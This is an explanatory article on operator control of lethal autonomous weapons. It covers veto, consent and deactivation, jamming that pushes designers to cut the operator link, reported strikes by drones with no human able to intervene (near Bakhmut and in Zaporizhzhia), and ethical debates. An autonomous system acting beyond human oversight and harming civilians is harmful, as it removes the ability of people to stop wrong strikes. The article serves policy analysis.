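# Human oversight of lethal autonomous weapons: the operator's veto and what military policies say about it

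## What is an autonomous weapon, and what would it mean for an operator to veto its strikes?

An autonomous weapon is one that can choose and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated it. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, detects and destroys enemy radar transmitters, and arguably fits the current American definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Militaries want more autonomous weapons partly because the weapons could keep fighting where an enemy jams radio links. Governments have discussed them at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. About 30 countries have called for a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The US government does not support a ban, and its policy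 does not prohibit the weapons.

One proposal short of a ban is to let the weapon choose and attack targets but give a human operator a veto, which is the power to stop an attack that will otherwise go ahead. How much control this gives the operator depends on when they can intervene in the attack and what the weapon does if they do nothing.

### The steps of an attack

*Targeting*, the U.S. Air Force's doctrine on the subject, lists six steps for attacking a target that turns up during operations: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The sequence is informally called the kill chain.

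- Find: a sensor detects something that may be a tank.
- Fix: further sensors or analysts establish that it is an enemy tank worth attacking, and locate it precisely enough to hit.
- Track: sensors keep it in continuous view.
- Target: staff check the strike against the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon and obtain approval. This can be the longest step.
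- Engage: someone confirms that the tank is hostile and orders the attack, and the weapon's operator carries it out.
- Assess: sensors examine the result, and commanders consider whether to strike again.

Machines can do much of this without counting as autonomous weapons under US policy. That policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is usually known as Directive 3000.09, and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the department to update it. Under its definitions, a semi-autonomous weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to operators, rank the ones that operators have selected, time the shot and home in on the target. The operator must still select the targets, which the department defines as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. So a semi-autonomous weapon can perform nearly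 all of find, fix and track and much of engage, and the line between it and an autonomous weapon falls roughly at the approval in the target step.

The steps also merge when one drone carries both the camera and the warhead. According to Air Force doctrine, finding and fixing may then happen at almost the same time, and the attack may go ahead without a lengthy approval process. This leaves fewer natural pauses in which a person could object.

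### Three categories and three loops

The Department of Defense calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without "further intervention by an operator." A semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system chooses its own targets, but its design lets operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur." (An engagement is one use of force against one target or group of targets, from selection to impact.) An autonomous weapon is therefore still autonomous if its operator can veto its strikes.

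Public debate more often refers to a decision loop. The Congressional Research Service matches "human in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" to supervised ones and "out of the loop" to full autonomy. The terms correspond only roughly, because a fire-and-forget missile counts as semi-autonomous if a person chose its target, even though that person, while "in the loop," may be unable to call it back and stop the strike. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a definition of out-of-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force "without any human input or interaction." Read literally, this definition would exclude any weapon that a person has to switch on.

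An observer also can't always tell from the hardware which category a weapon belongs to. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. Just Security concludes that the company's customers run a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the think tank CSIS, argues that people still think of the weapon as the thing that flies, when the software that combines sensor feeds and assigns targets to many drones may be what selects the targets. If so, an operator who watches a single drone could be failing to supervise the system that makes the selection.

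### Consent, veto, deactivation and activation

People who call for "human control" may mean any of four powers, and a weapon can allow some of them without the others.

An operator with a veto can stop an attack that the weapon would otherwise carry out, whereas a weapon that needs the operator's consent does not attack until the operator approves. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) places both arrangements on a five-level scale. At level 3, the program selects a target and a human must approve it. At level 4, the program selects a target and the human has "restricted time to veto." Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adapt this scale but describe level 4 as the power to override the program and abort the attack, and they don't mention a time limit.

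Consent and veto modes could give the operator the same screen and the same two buttons. They differ in what happens when the operator presses neither, whether from distraction, doubt, injury or a jammed radio. The weapon holds its fire if it needs consent but fires if the operator has only a veto. Inattention therefore tends to cause missed targets under consent and wrong strikes under a veto. Sharkey objects to the veto because an attack that proceeds by default undermines the law's presumptions in favor of civilians. He also rejects consent that amounts to simply approving machine-chosen targets, because operators may approve too readily.

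Some weapons let an operator both consent to a strike and veto it afterwards. The operator might approve a target, then abort the attack after seeing a school bus pull up beside it. With a fire-and-forget missile, the operator can consent to the strike but cannot stop it after launch.

Deactivation, a blunter measure, switches off the weapon or its ability to engage. This prevents later attacks but may not stop a munition already in flight. A person next to the weapon can deactivate it by hand, without a radio. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, points out that the 2012 directive relied on this advantage. It exempted certain defensive supervised weapons from senior review (high-level approval before development and again before fielding) only if people were located with them. The 2023 revision dropped that condition.

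A commander first decides to activate the weapon against a certain type of target, in a certain place and for a certain time. Every autonomous weapon involves this decision, and it matters a good deal in American policy. The Congressional Research Service explains that the required "human judgment over the use of force" means broader human involvement in how, when, where and why the military uses the weapon, not manual control of it. It is disputed whether a decision made hours earlier and far away is enough. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) treat it as an open question how distant in time or space a person can be from an act and still control it.

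### One drone, four modes

If a commander marks an area on a map and sends an armed drone to destroy enemy tanks there, the same drone could fly the mission in four ways.

| Mode | Who chooses the tank, and when | If the operator stays silent | If the radio link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, target chosen before launch | The operator picks a particular tank from a reconnaissance image; the drone flies out and homes in on it | The attack goes ahead, because the operator has already approved it | The attack goes ahead; any power to recall the drone is gone |
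| Semi-autonomous, consent during flight | The drone finds a tank and sends an image; the operator approves or refuses | The drone holds its fire | Before approval, no attack. After approval, the drone may finish the attack on that tank alone |
| Operator-supervised (veto) | The drone picks a tank and reports it; the operator can call off the attack until a cut-off point | The drone attacks | The drone attacks with nobody able to stop it, unless its designers made a lost link mean "hold" |
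| Autonomous, unsupervised | The commander sets the area, target type and time limit before launch; the drone picks the tank | The drone attacks; nobody is watching | Nothing changes |

Links between operators and unmanned systems routinely fail. According to CSIS, most of today's unmanned systems depend on a continuous connection to an operator and crash or drift off course without it. Michael Carey writes in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that in Ukraine, the human role in a drone strike often ends when the drone locks onto its target, hundreds of meters before impact.

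A lost link causes the most difficulty for the supervised drone, because its designers must decide in advance whether it will hold or continue its attack. If it holds, an enemy can disarm it by jamming the link, and if it continues, jamming removes the operator's veto and leaves an unsupervised autonomous weapon over the battlefield. The problem is simpler for a drone that needs the operator's consent during flight. It will not attack any tank the operator has not approved, so some missions will achieve nothing.

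### The tanks that scatter

All this assumes that everyone can tell which targets an operator has selected, which can be hard for groups of targets. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, writes that the phrase "specific target group" had caused "considerable confusion", and he considers the definition added in 2023 the revision's most significant clarification. Under that definition, the group must be discrete, such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks", and not a general class of targets or a type such as one model of tank. Letting munitions divide an approved group among themselves is well-established practice. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) describes two-stage weapons in which a carrier releases submunitions over a group that an operator has chosen, and each submunition then selects its own target within that group.

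Just Security describes a case that is hard to fit within the definition. Aerial reconnaissance spots a formation of tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it. When the drones arrive, the tanks have split up and taken cover. May the drones search for the tanks one by one?

One can argue that an operator did select these targets, since they are the same vehicles and driving into a wood does not undo the selection. But the drones may have no way to distinguish the formation's tanks from any others under the trees. They can recognize tanks, and "tanks" is a type of target, which the definition excludes. Confining the search to the marked area makes mistakes less likely, but "tanks in the marked area" is still a type of target.

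Air Force doctrine suggests where to draw the line, although it wasn't written for this purpose. If sensors lose continuous track of a target, the attackers may have to repeat the fix step and possibly the find step. So if a surveillance aircraft followed each tank from the formation to its hiding place, and the drones have that track, the original approval plausibly still covers the tanks. If the track broke, the tank has to be identified again. If a drone does this and attacks without asking an operator, it is selecting its own target, and the swarm has gone from semi-autonomous to autonomous use mid-mission with no change to its software.

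The directive does not settle the matter, because it defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what the weapon "is intended to" engage. A lawyer could argue that a swarm built and sent to attack intact formations remains semi-autonomous whatever the tanks do. That may be a fair reading, but the label would then no longer show whether a person or the swarm chose the tank.

The operator's powers matter more here than the weapon's label. If the operator must consent during flight, each drone sends a fresh image and waits for approval. If the operator has only a veto, each drone attacks unless the operator can judge, in the time left, that this tank is the wrong one. If the drones have no link to the operator, the only human decision is the approval given before launch, for a formation that no longer exists. Just Security notes that if the swarm then violates the law of war, it is unclear whether or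 how the commander who gave that approval would bear responsibility.

### What a veto needs in order to matter

An operator with a stop button may still be unable to veto a strike. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which is about AI systems in general, calls a broken stop button a "pseudo-option" because it only seems to give a person influence. On its account, overseers are effective only if they have the power to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, control their own actions and have intentions that suit the role. For an operator watching a weapon, these requirements amount to five conditions, and the veto fails if any one is missing.

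1. A working link. The order to stop must reach the weapon, and the weapon must still be able to obey it. A missile with no abort function fails this test even over a perfect radio connection.

2. Time. The interval between the operator's first sight of the chosen target and the last moment for an abort must be longer than the time needed to notice, judge and act, plus the delay in transmission.

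3. Information. The operator must be able to see what the weapon is about to attack and to recognize a mistake. A symbol marked "tank" on a screen does not reveal whether the tank belonged to the approved formation, or who is standing beside it. Sharkey sets a higher bar: full awareness of the target area when the attack begins, and the means to perceive any change since the planning.

4. Authority. The person at the screen must be free to stop the attack without first asking a superior, or the superior must be able to answer within the time available. Sterz and colleagues count as a pseudo-option any setting where others disregard the overseer's actions by default.

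5. Willingness. The operator must be alert enough to intervene and prepared to overrule the machine, including when it is usually right and when a wrongly stopped attack could cost the lives of soldiers on the operator's own side. Designers have only partial influence over this. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that they may not be able to prevent ill-intentioned oversight, but suggests that more motivating and satisfying work could make suitable intentions more likely.

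## How can operators stop weapons now in service, and when can they not?

Operators can most reliably stop a weapon that is nearby and controlled by cable, as ship and base defenses with automatic modes are. Loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears, usually depend on a radio link that an enemy can jam. Some of the newest drones in Ukraine apparently have no link to an operator.

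### Ship and base defenses

Phalanx, a radar-guided Gatling gun, is the last defense of many warships against incoming missiles, and a land version protects bases from rockets and mortar shells. In manual mode, the gun tracks a target, signals a recommendation to fire and waits for an operator to press a button. In automatic mode, it fires by itself at anything whose speed and course fit its threat settings, and the operator has a hold-fire control. Sailors can choose at a control panel whether the gun needs their consent to fire or gives them only a veto.

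The operator's veto over the Phalanx, a ship's defensive gun, is weak because a burst lasts only seconds. During the Gulf War in February 1991, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff (metal strips that confuse radar) to decoy an Iraqi missile. A Phalanx on the nearby frigate USS Jarrett, running in automatic mode, locked onto the chaff and fired, and four rounds hit the Missouri.

Aegis, the combat system of American destroyers, lets the crew decide more in advance. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how crews write rules, called doctrine statements, that define which radar tracks the system treats as threats. The rules can use a track's speed, altitude, heading and electronic identification. The crew also sets how much the system does automatically when a track matches. At the lower settings, a person must act before a missile launches. At the most automatic setting, which suits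 attacks too fast or too dense for people to handle, the system launches unless someone stops it. The crew can also deactivate the weapon with a key-operated switch that breaks the firing circuit, which prevents every launch regardless of the software's output.

Patriot air-defense batteries have a similar choice of modes. In the semi-automatic mode, an operator in the control van orders each launch. In the automatic mode, meant mainly for ballistic missiles, the battery launches unless an operator intervenes. The crew sees the object only as a symbol, which the software has labeled as an aircraft or a missile, friendly or hostile. If the label is wrong, the operator can therefore make the same mistake as the software. Patriot batteries shot down two allied jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

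Israel's Iron Dome calculates where each incoming rocket will land and ignores those headed for open ground. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) describes an operator who must decide almost instantly whether to launch an interceptor. By that description, Iron Dome needs an operator's approval before it fires, although someone with only seconds to decide may do little more than confirm the computer's recommendation.

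Whether a crew must try to stop an interceptor already in flight depends on the order it receives. In American air-defense terminology, "cease engagement" stops the firing sequence against one target but lets missiles in flight continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency order that also requires the crew to keep missiles in flight from hitting, if technically possible. The missile must still be able to receive and respond to a command, which Phalanx rounds can never do after they are fired.

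### Loitering munitions with and without an abort

The American Switchblade 600 is a small drone with a warhead, and its operator steers it by watching video from its camera. Earlier versions could pursue a selected target after losing the link, according to Just Security, but operators still flew them until the final dive. AeroVironment, the manufacturer, advertises a "wave-off" function that lets the operator call off an attack and send the drone back to circling. The operator therefore has both consent and a veto until late in the attack. Anduril's Altius also lets an operator abort, but its software can handle many more of the operator's tasks, including coordinating a team of drones under one person.

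After launch, the crew of an Israeli Harpy can neither choose its target nor call off its attack. Before launch, the crew chooses the search area and the kinds of radar signal to look for. The drone then circles until it detects a matching signal and dives at the source. It has no camera, so the crew cannot see what is next to the radar. The crew controls the attack only through the decision to launch. This is easier to defend for Harpy than for most weapons because few things other than military radars emit such signals.

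The Harop, a later weapon from the same manufacturer, carries a camera and a data link, so an operator can choose the target and break off the attack. But an enemy could jam the link.

### When an abort comes too late

Every munition has a point after which no order can save the target, because the order has to reach the munition while it still has enough time and space to climb away or steer toward empty ground.

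Suppose a drone dives at 50 meters per second. The abort order takes half a second to arrive and the drone needs two more seconds to pull up, so it travels 125 meters after the operator presses the button. If the operator takes three seconds to notice a child and press the button, the drone travels another 150 meters, for a total of 275. An operator who first sees the child when the drone is 250 meters away is therefore too late, even if the link works perfectly. With the same delays, a cruise missile flying five times as fast would need almost 1.4 kilometers.

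These figures are only illustrative, and in practice the link often fails earlier. As a drone descends, hills and buildings come between it and the operator's antenna, and jammers tend to be near valuable targets. The operator may lose the video feed just as it becomes detailed enough to reveal a mistake.

### How jamming pushes designers to drop the link

Designers have responded to jamming by having the weapon itself control more of the attack. They began with guidance that takes over once an operator has picked a target. Janes reported from a NATO-Ukraine forum in Kraków that Ukraine was deploying drones that engage preselected targets by themselves, to make the drones less vulnerable to jamming.

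Ukraine used a more capable version in June 2025 in Operation Spiderweb, a drone raid on airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators still selected the final targets on their screens, but each drone could adjust its path after losing the signal and use its onboard vision to identify and prioritize targets. Neither side was yet fielding AI drones at scale at that time, according to a Business Insider article excerpted in the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*.

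This kind of guidance removes the operator's veto but not consent, because a person has already chosen the target when the link drops. Consent also becomes difficult when the drone must fly far beyond the front to look for a target whose position nobody knows in advance. Ukraine's defense ministry says that Russian electronic warfare can jam or spoof the navigation of attack drones more than 50 kilometers behind the front line. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026) reports that the ministry's solution is onboard neural networks that help drones get past air defenses, identify and engage targets, and tell real equipment from decoys.

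The Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian research group, explains the same pressure on the Russian side in AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"), published in November 2026. A computer the size of a credit card can navigate a drone by camera and keep it on course toward a moving target that an operator has chosen. This defeats the jammers around the target and helps where terrain blocks the signal. A more expensive civilian module, Nvidia's Jetson Orin, can also find and classify targets. In theory, an operator then confirms the choice. Molfar argues that dropping the confirmation requires no new hardware or software and would let Russia hunt moving targets across a whole area without a satellite network like Starlink or a chain of radio relays. If the drones are cheap and numerous enough, Molfar adds, even an error rate of 25% would not deter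 Russia. Molfar is judging military usefulness here, and an error could be a strike on a civilian vehicle.

Both armies avoid this outcome by controlling some drones through a trailing fiber-optic cable, which an enemy cannot jam. The cable carries video and commands until impact, so the operator can veto a strike until the drone is too close to its target to turn away. But the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, so these drones are poorly suited to the long-range missions where the pressure for autonomy is greatest.

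### The test near Bakhmut

The first widely discussed claim of an autonomous attack came from Libya. According to a 2021 report to the UN Security Council, government forces there used Turkish Kargu-2 drones against convoys and retreating fighters, and the drones did not need a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, but Just Security notes that the manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes.

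In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, made a more explicit claim. He told *New Scientist* that in a 2024 test, ten quadcopters flew toward Russian positions near Bakhmut in what he called "Terminator mode." AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying that there was no connection to the drones and no video, and that "everything it sees will be killed." Operators later flew other drones over the area to inspect the result. According to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, he said they found that the swarm had hit "a couple of soldiers" and one truck.

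If this account is accurate, people chose the area and when to launch the drones, but nobody chose which soldiers to target or could have called the drones back. Under the US definition, the drones would be unsupervised autonomous weapons, and their instruction was unusually broad.

Kokhanovskyy is the only source for the account. UNITED24 Media, which the Ukrainian government backs, calls his statements the only evidence to date that such a weapon has killed soldiers. Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably won't, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), because officially Ukraine does not field weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement. A drone maker also has a commercial reason to talk up its drones' abilities, although Kokhanovskyy says the company has not repeated the test. A later opinion article, Castellanos-Jankiewicz's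 *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026), omits these reservations and presents the deaths of at least two soldiers as fact.

Outsiders may never be able to settle the matter. Small Wars Journal notes that a weapon with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video. Cutting the link therefore removes the operator's veto and most of the record that would show whether it was needed.

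Ukraine's current position is not entirely clear either. UNITED24 Media reports that the defense ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a human to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. But former defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that in Russian-annexed Crimea, Ukrainian forces are testing AI systems that select targets independently. Both statements can be true if the rules exempt tests, or if a person still verifies the targets the software selects.

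### Russia's V2U

Russia first deployed the V2U, a strike drone, in February 2025, according to Just Security. Ukrainian military intelligence published details of its construction that June. In *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, Hubina (2025) quotes the agency as calling the drone's key feature the "ability to autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence." Kohanets reports in *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* that the drone navigates by comparing live camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. It can therefore fly without satellite navigation.

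Recovered wreckage is good evidence of what a drone carries but weaker evidence of what its software did on a given flight. Calibre Defence concludes that the V2U's camera and computer could let it detect, identify and engage Ukrainian forces by itself if its developers had trained the models well, but cautions that there is "likely a lot of nuance" in the claim. The public evidence supports the claim that the V2U can attack without an operator, but does not establish that the drone, rather than a person, picked the target in any particular strike.

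Officials on both sides have since said that such drones are in use. Russia's deputy defense minister, Yunus-bek Yevkurov, said in August 2026 that the army was increasingly using small drones with AI elements that can find and hit targets themselves, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *俄军加大使用自行打击目标的带有人工智能无人机* (2026). In September, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's President Zelensky, named the V2U and a new version of the Molniya drone as autonomous. He said that Russian systems can recognize a soldier by the presence of a weapon and that Ukraine was not yet using this technology on a mass scale. The Russian state broadcaster RT reported his remarks in an article by Скубей (2026), *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* ("Russia has long used such technologies"). Both officials had reasons to stress Russia's progress, Yevkurov to impress and Beskrestnov to warn.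 Neither statement describes what operators can still do once a drone is in the air.

### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, Russian drones attacked a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One exploded nearby and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. *The New York Times* reported on August 24 that the drone had been searching for its final target without an operator.

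Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the evidence the newspaper got from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. The drones were Molniyas with video cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found Jetson Orin computers inside the drones. The computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was not encrypted, so experts could view the stored terrain images and the code, which they said showed what kinds of targets the drone could recognize and attack.

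The investigators concluded from this that an operator had programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station, and that its software looked for propane tanks on the approach. The drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded there without reaching the tanks, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

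The missing antennas and the radio silence are strong evidence that nobody could have stopped the drone in flight. Outsiders have less evidence about how it selected targets, because that depends on what Ukrainian experts say they read in the code. *Times* reporters photographed the computers in two other wrecked drones, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three. A Jetson Orin alone does not prove that a weapon selects its own targets, since the same computer can navigate or follow a target that a person has chosen. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reports the module in several types of Russian strike weapon, and those weapons may not all use it in the same way.

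News reports called the drone fully autonomous, and Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted "without a human in the loop." Whether the drone meets the US definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what counts as the target. If the target was the gas station, a person selected it and the software chose only where to hit it, but if the target was a propane tank, the software selected it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz takes the second view and writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim."

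Under either interpretation, nobody had a veto. It is less clear that a veto would have saved anyone, because an operator with a working video link might have noticed the building, steered around it and still flown the drone into the tanks.

### Changing the mode by software or by order

The Zaporizhzhia case is unusual because the missing antennas alone show that the operator had no veto. The hardware of most weapons permits several modes, and the user chooses among them.

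The clearest example is Altius, which can attack by itself but whose operators reportedly approve each target. Just Security attributes this restriction to both the system's design and its standard operating procedure. If only procedure requires approval, a commander could order crews to let attacks proceed unless they object. If the software enforces it, someone would have to change a setting or install an update. Either change would mean that the operator could veto an attack but would no longer have to approve it.

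Militaries are not well set up to track such changes. Small Wars Journal observes that they tend to write rules for a piece of equipment, buy it and then maintain it, whereas a software update a week later can greatly expand what it does. Kokhanovskyy's next project is a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that needs a human only at the last step, and an earlier item in Small Wars Journal (2026) adds "for now."

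Human control is easier to remove with a software update than to restore, because an update can disable the operator's veto on a drone that has a radio but cannot add one to a drone built without an antenna.

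## Should an operator be able to veto every strike?

People who want a human veto over autonomous weapons usually give some of these four reasons: respect for the people killed requires a person to take part in each decision to kill, someone must be answerable for the deaths, people catch errors that machines miss, and a pause can stop a conflict from escalating. Not all of these reasons lead to a veto. Respect is mainly a reason to require the operator's consent to each strike, and answerability may need only a responsible commander. The case for a veto rests mostly on catching errors, so it depends on how often operators and machines make mistakes and how much harm those mistakes do.

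### A person in each decision to kill

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) proposes a treaty that would prohibit taking human lives without "an informed and considered human decision" in each use of force. Asaro, a philosopher who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, starts from the premises that a killing in war is arbitrary unless someone has weighed whether it is justified, and that this weighing takes human judgment. To decide whether a civilian has joined the fighting, for example, a soldier has to interpret what the person is doing, why, and what harm could follow. Asaro doubts that software can do this, and he argues that even performing well on such tasks would not entitle it to decide.

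Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) bases the argument on dignity. The organization would object even to a machine that never hit the wrong person, because it thinks respect for dignity depends on the process behind a killing as well as the result. In its view, a machine that matches people to profiles of weight, heat or sound treats them as data points and cannot understand the value of a life.

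If this argument succeeds, it supports requiring consent rather than a veto, because under a veto a strike can go ahead without anyone deliberately deciding on it. Asaro's ban would cover a weapon that works this way. But he does not think consent is always enough, because a poorly trained person who approves a stream of targets by pressing a button "may be no better than an automaton."

The best objection defends the weapons by appealing to dignity. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, Kahn (2022) imagines an officer in a just war who needs to capture a position. The only soldiers available would probably attack civilians, but an advanced autonomous weapon could tell civilians from fighters very accurately. Kahn argues that respect for dignity permits the officer to send the weapon, and requires it if capturing the position would save civilians from large-scale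 abuse. Killing enemy soldiers by machine may express contempt for them, but he thinks protecting civilians matters more.

Kahn's weapon is hypothetical, and he is willing to grant that the autonomous weapons of 2022 were too crude to qualify. His example also omits the option of sending the same weapon and having the officer approve each target. Dignity would then be a reason to skip the officer's approval only if waiting for it made the weapon less accurate or the mission impossible.

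Another objection is that the machine is only a tool, so a person does decide to kill. Sparrow's *Robots and respect* (2016) points out that an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometers away is unlikely to know who is there. If that officer can show the respect owed to an enemy, it is unclear why an officer who launches an autonomous weapon cannot. Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, nevertheless favors a ban. He thinks most people feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats that person like vermin, and that shared attitudes partly determine what counts as disrespect.

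This makes the argument depend on public feeling, which could change or differ between weapons. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect* argues that militaries can take such attitudes into account without a comprehensive ban. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), an opinion survey in nine countries, separately measures principled opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions and opposition based on results such as harm to civilians. A veto might reassure people who worry about results, but it is less likely to satisfy people who object on principle, because the machine still decides whenever the operator does nothing.

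### Someone to answer for a wrong strike

The argument from responsibility comes from an earlier paper, Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), which imagines an aircraft with advanced artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the aircraft has its own reasons for the attack. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge the pilot with a war crime.

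Sparrow considers who could be tried in the pilot's place. Blaming the programmers would be unfair if they had warned the military of the risk, or if the system had learned behavior they could not predict. The commander sent the aircraft but did not choose its target. Punishing the machine would achieve nothing, because it cannot suffer. Philosophers call this lack of anyone to hold responsible the responsibility gap. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon is wrong, because a just war requires that someone be answerable for the deaths. He compares the machine to a child soldier, who is too independent for commanders to control fully but not mature enough to bear the blame.

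The argument is about machines that form their own aims and learn from experience. Sparrow wrote in 2007 that existing weapons raised no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons, and *Robots and respect* accepts that some planned autonomous weapons would probably have no agency. According to investigators, somebody programmed the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia to fly to a gas station in a city. That person and their commanders can answer for the choice, so explaining who is responsible hardly requires a theory of machine agency.

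Other philosophers think armies can fill the responsibility gap even for more independent machines. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, where a senior person agrees in advance to answer for whatever the weapon does. This would give the victims' families someone to hold responsible, but a person can agree to take the blame without deserving it. In *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong*, Robillard (2017) argues that there are no killer robots to blame, "just us."

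*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* describes the hardest case for these replies, in which everyone took reasonable care and the weapon still made an indiscriminate attack. Sparrow acknowledges that accidents with ordinary weapons can also leave nobody to blame, and objects only to weapons that would typically have this result.

A veto does less to close the responsibility gap than one might expect. It links each strike to a particular operator, but that operator may have had only four seconds and a symbol on a screen to judge by. Asaro argues that such pressure reduces a person's responsibility, and that designing a system to create it is irresponsible. Requiring the operator's consent works better if the operator has time to think, and Sparrow accepts that this would avoid the problem for a while. But the argument from responsibility strictly requires neither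 power, only a commander who understood the weapon's limits, could have decided not to use it, and chose where and for how long it would search.

### Shells, missiles and the decision to launch

Defenders of autonomous weapons see no reason to insist on a veto for a drone, because nobody can recall an artillery shell either, and few people think that makes artillery immoral. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) gives the example of a future air-to air missile used where communications do not work. A commander authorizes the use of force, an operator launches the missile, and the missile then searches for a target with image-recognition software. Nobody can overrule it after launch. Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the US directive in 2023, compares this with firing a radar-guided missile today, except that "the seeker used to identify the target is now smarter."

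The usual reply is that a person chose the shell's target. A gunner who aims at a bunker has already agreed to destroy it, so there is less need for a second chance to object. With Horowitz's missile, however, the operator approves a search and the software picks the aircraft.

The two weapons also fail in different ways. A stray shell normally lands near the gunner's aim point within a minute or two of firing. A searching weapon can fly for hours and then precisely hit the wrong object anywhere in its search area, and every weapon with the same software may make the same mistake. Sparrow accepts the comparison with artillery for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but he finds it odd to defend a "smart" weapon by saying it is no worse than a "dumb" one.

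Some familiar weapons fall in between. An officer who fires a cruise missile chooses a place without knowing who is there, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. *Robots and respect* notes that many people are uneasy about mines for this reason, so the comparison could count against mines as easily as in favor of drones. The artillery argument shows that a veto after launch is not always necessary, but not that a weapon may choose its own target.

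Horowitz also argues that the human judgment that matters comes before launch. A commander decides that force is justified, knows from testing what the weapon can do, and remains accountable for sending it. In his example, a commander sends autonomous aircraft to attack enemy bombers in an active war zone. The commander has not picked any particular bomber, but has decided that bombers there are targets.

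Under "mission command," which NATO and many Western militaries have adopted, leaders set an operation's purpose and limits, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to extend this approach to machines. They argue that "meaningful human control," the standard campaigners favor, assumes a machine with little autonomy and a person who micromanages it.

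The comparison with subordinates has a weakness. Soldiers ordered to seize a bridge will probably stop if they find it full of refugees, because they understand what the order was for, whereas a drone will stop only if its designers or commander foresaw something similar. Hepworth and colleagues answer "Yes and No" on whether machines can meet several principles of mission command. Judgment before launch is therefore only as good as the commander's forecast, which will be better for some places than for others. Horowitz likewise thinks autonomous weapons are easiest to justify on "cleaner" battlefields and expects that an autonomous tank would need a large degree of human oversight.

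### Errors that people catch and errors they make

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) uses a 2009 firefight to argue that people should keep the decision to kill in close combat. Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, that August. Twenty hours into the fight, radio intercepts showed that the enemy was closing in, the platoon's snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire, but the location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded.

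Ramos accepts that software might have flagged contradictions in what he was hearing. But he thinks software computes probabilities and cannot judge what a scene means. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. *Robots and respect* adds that a tank may be decommissioned and sitting in a playground, and that a machine may struggle to tell an unconscious soldier from one lying in ambush.

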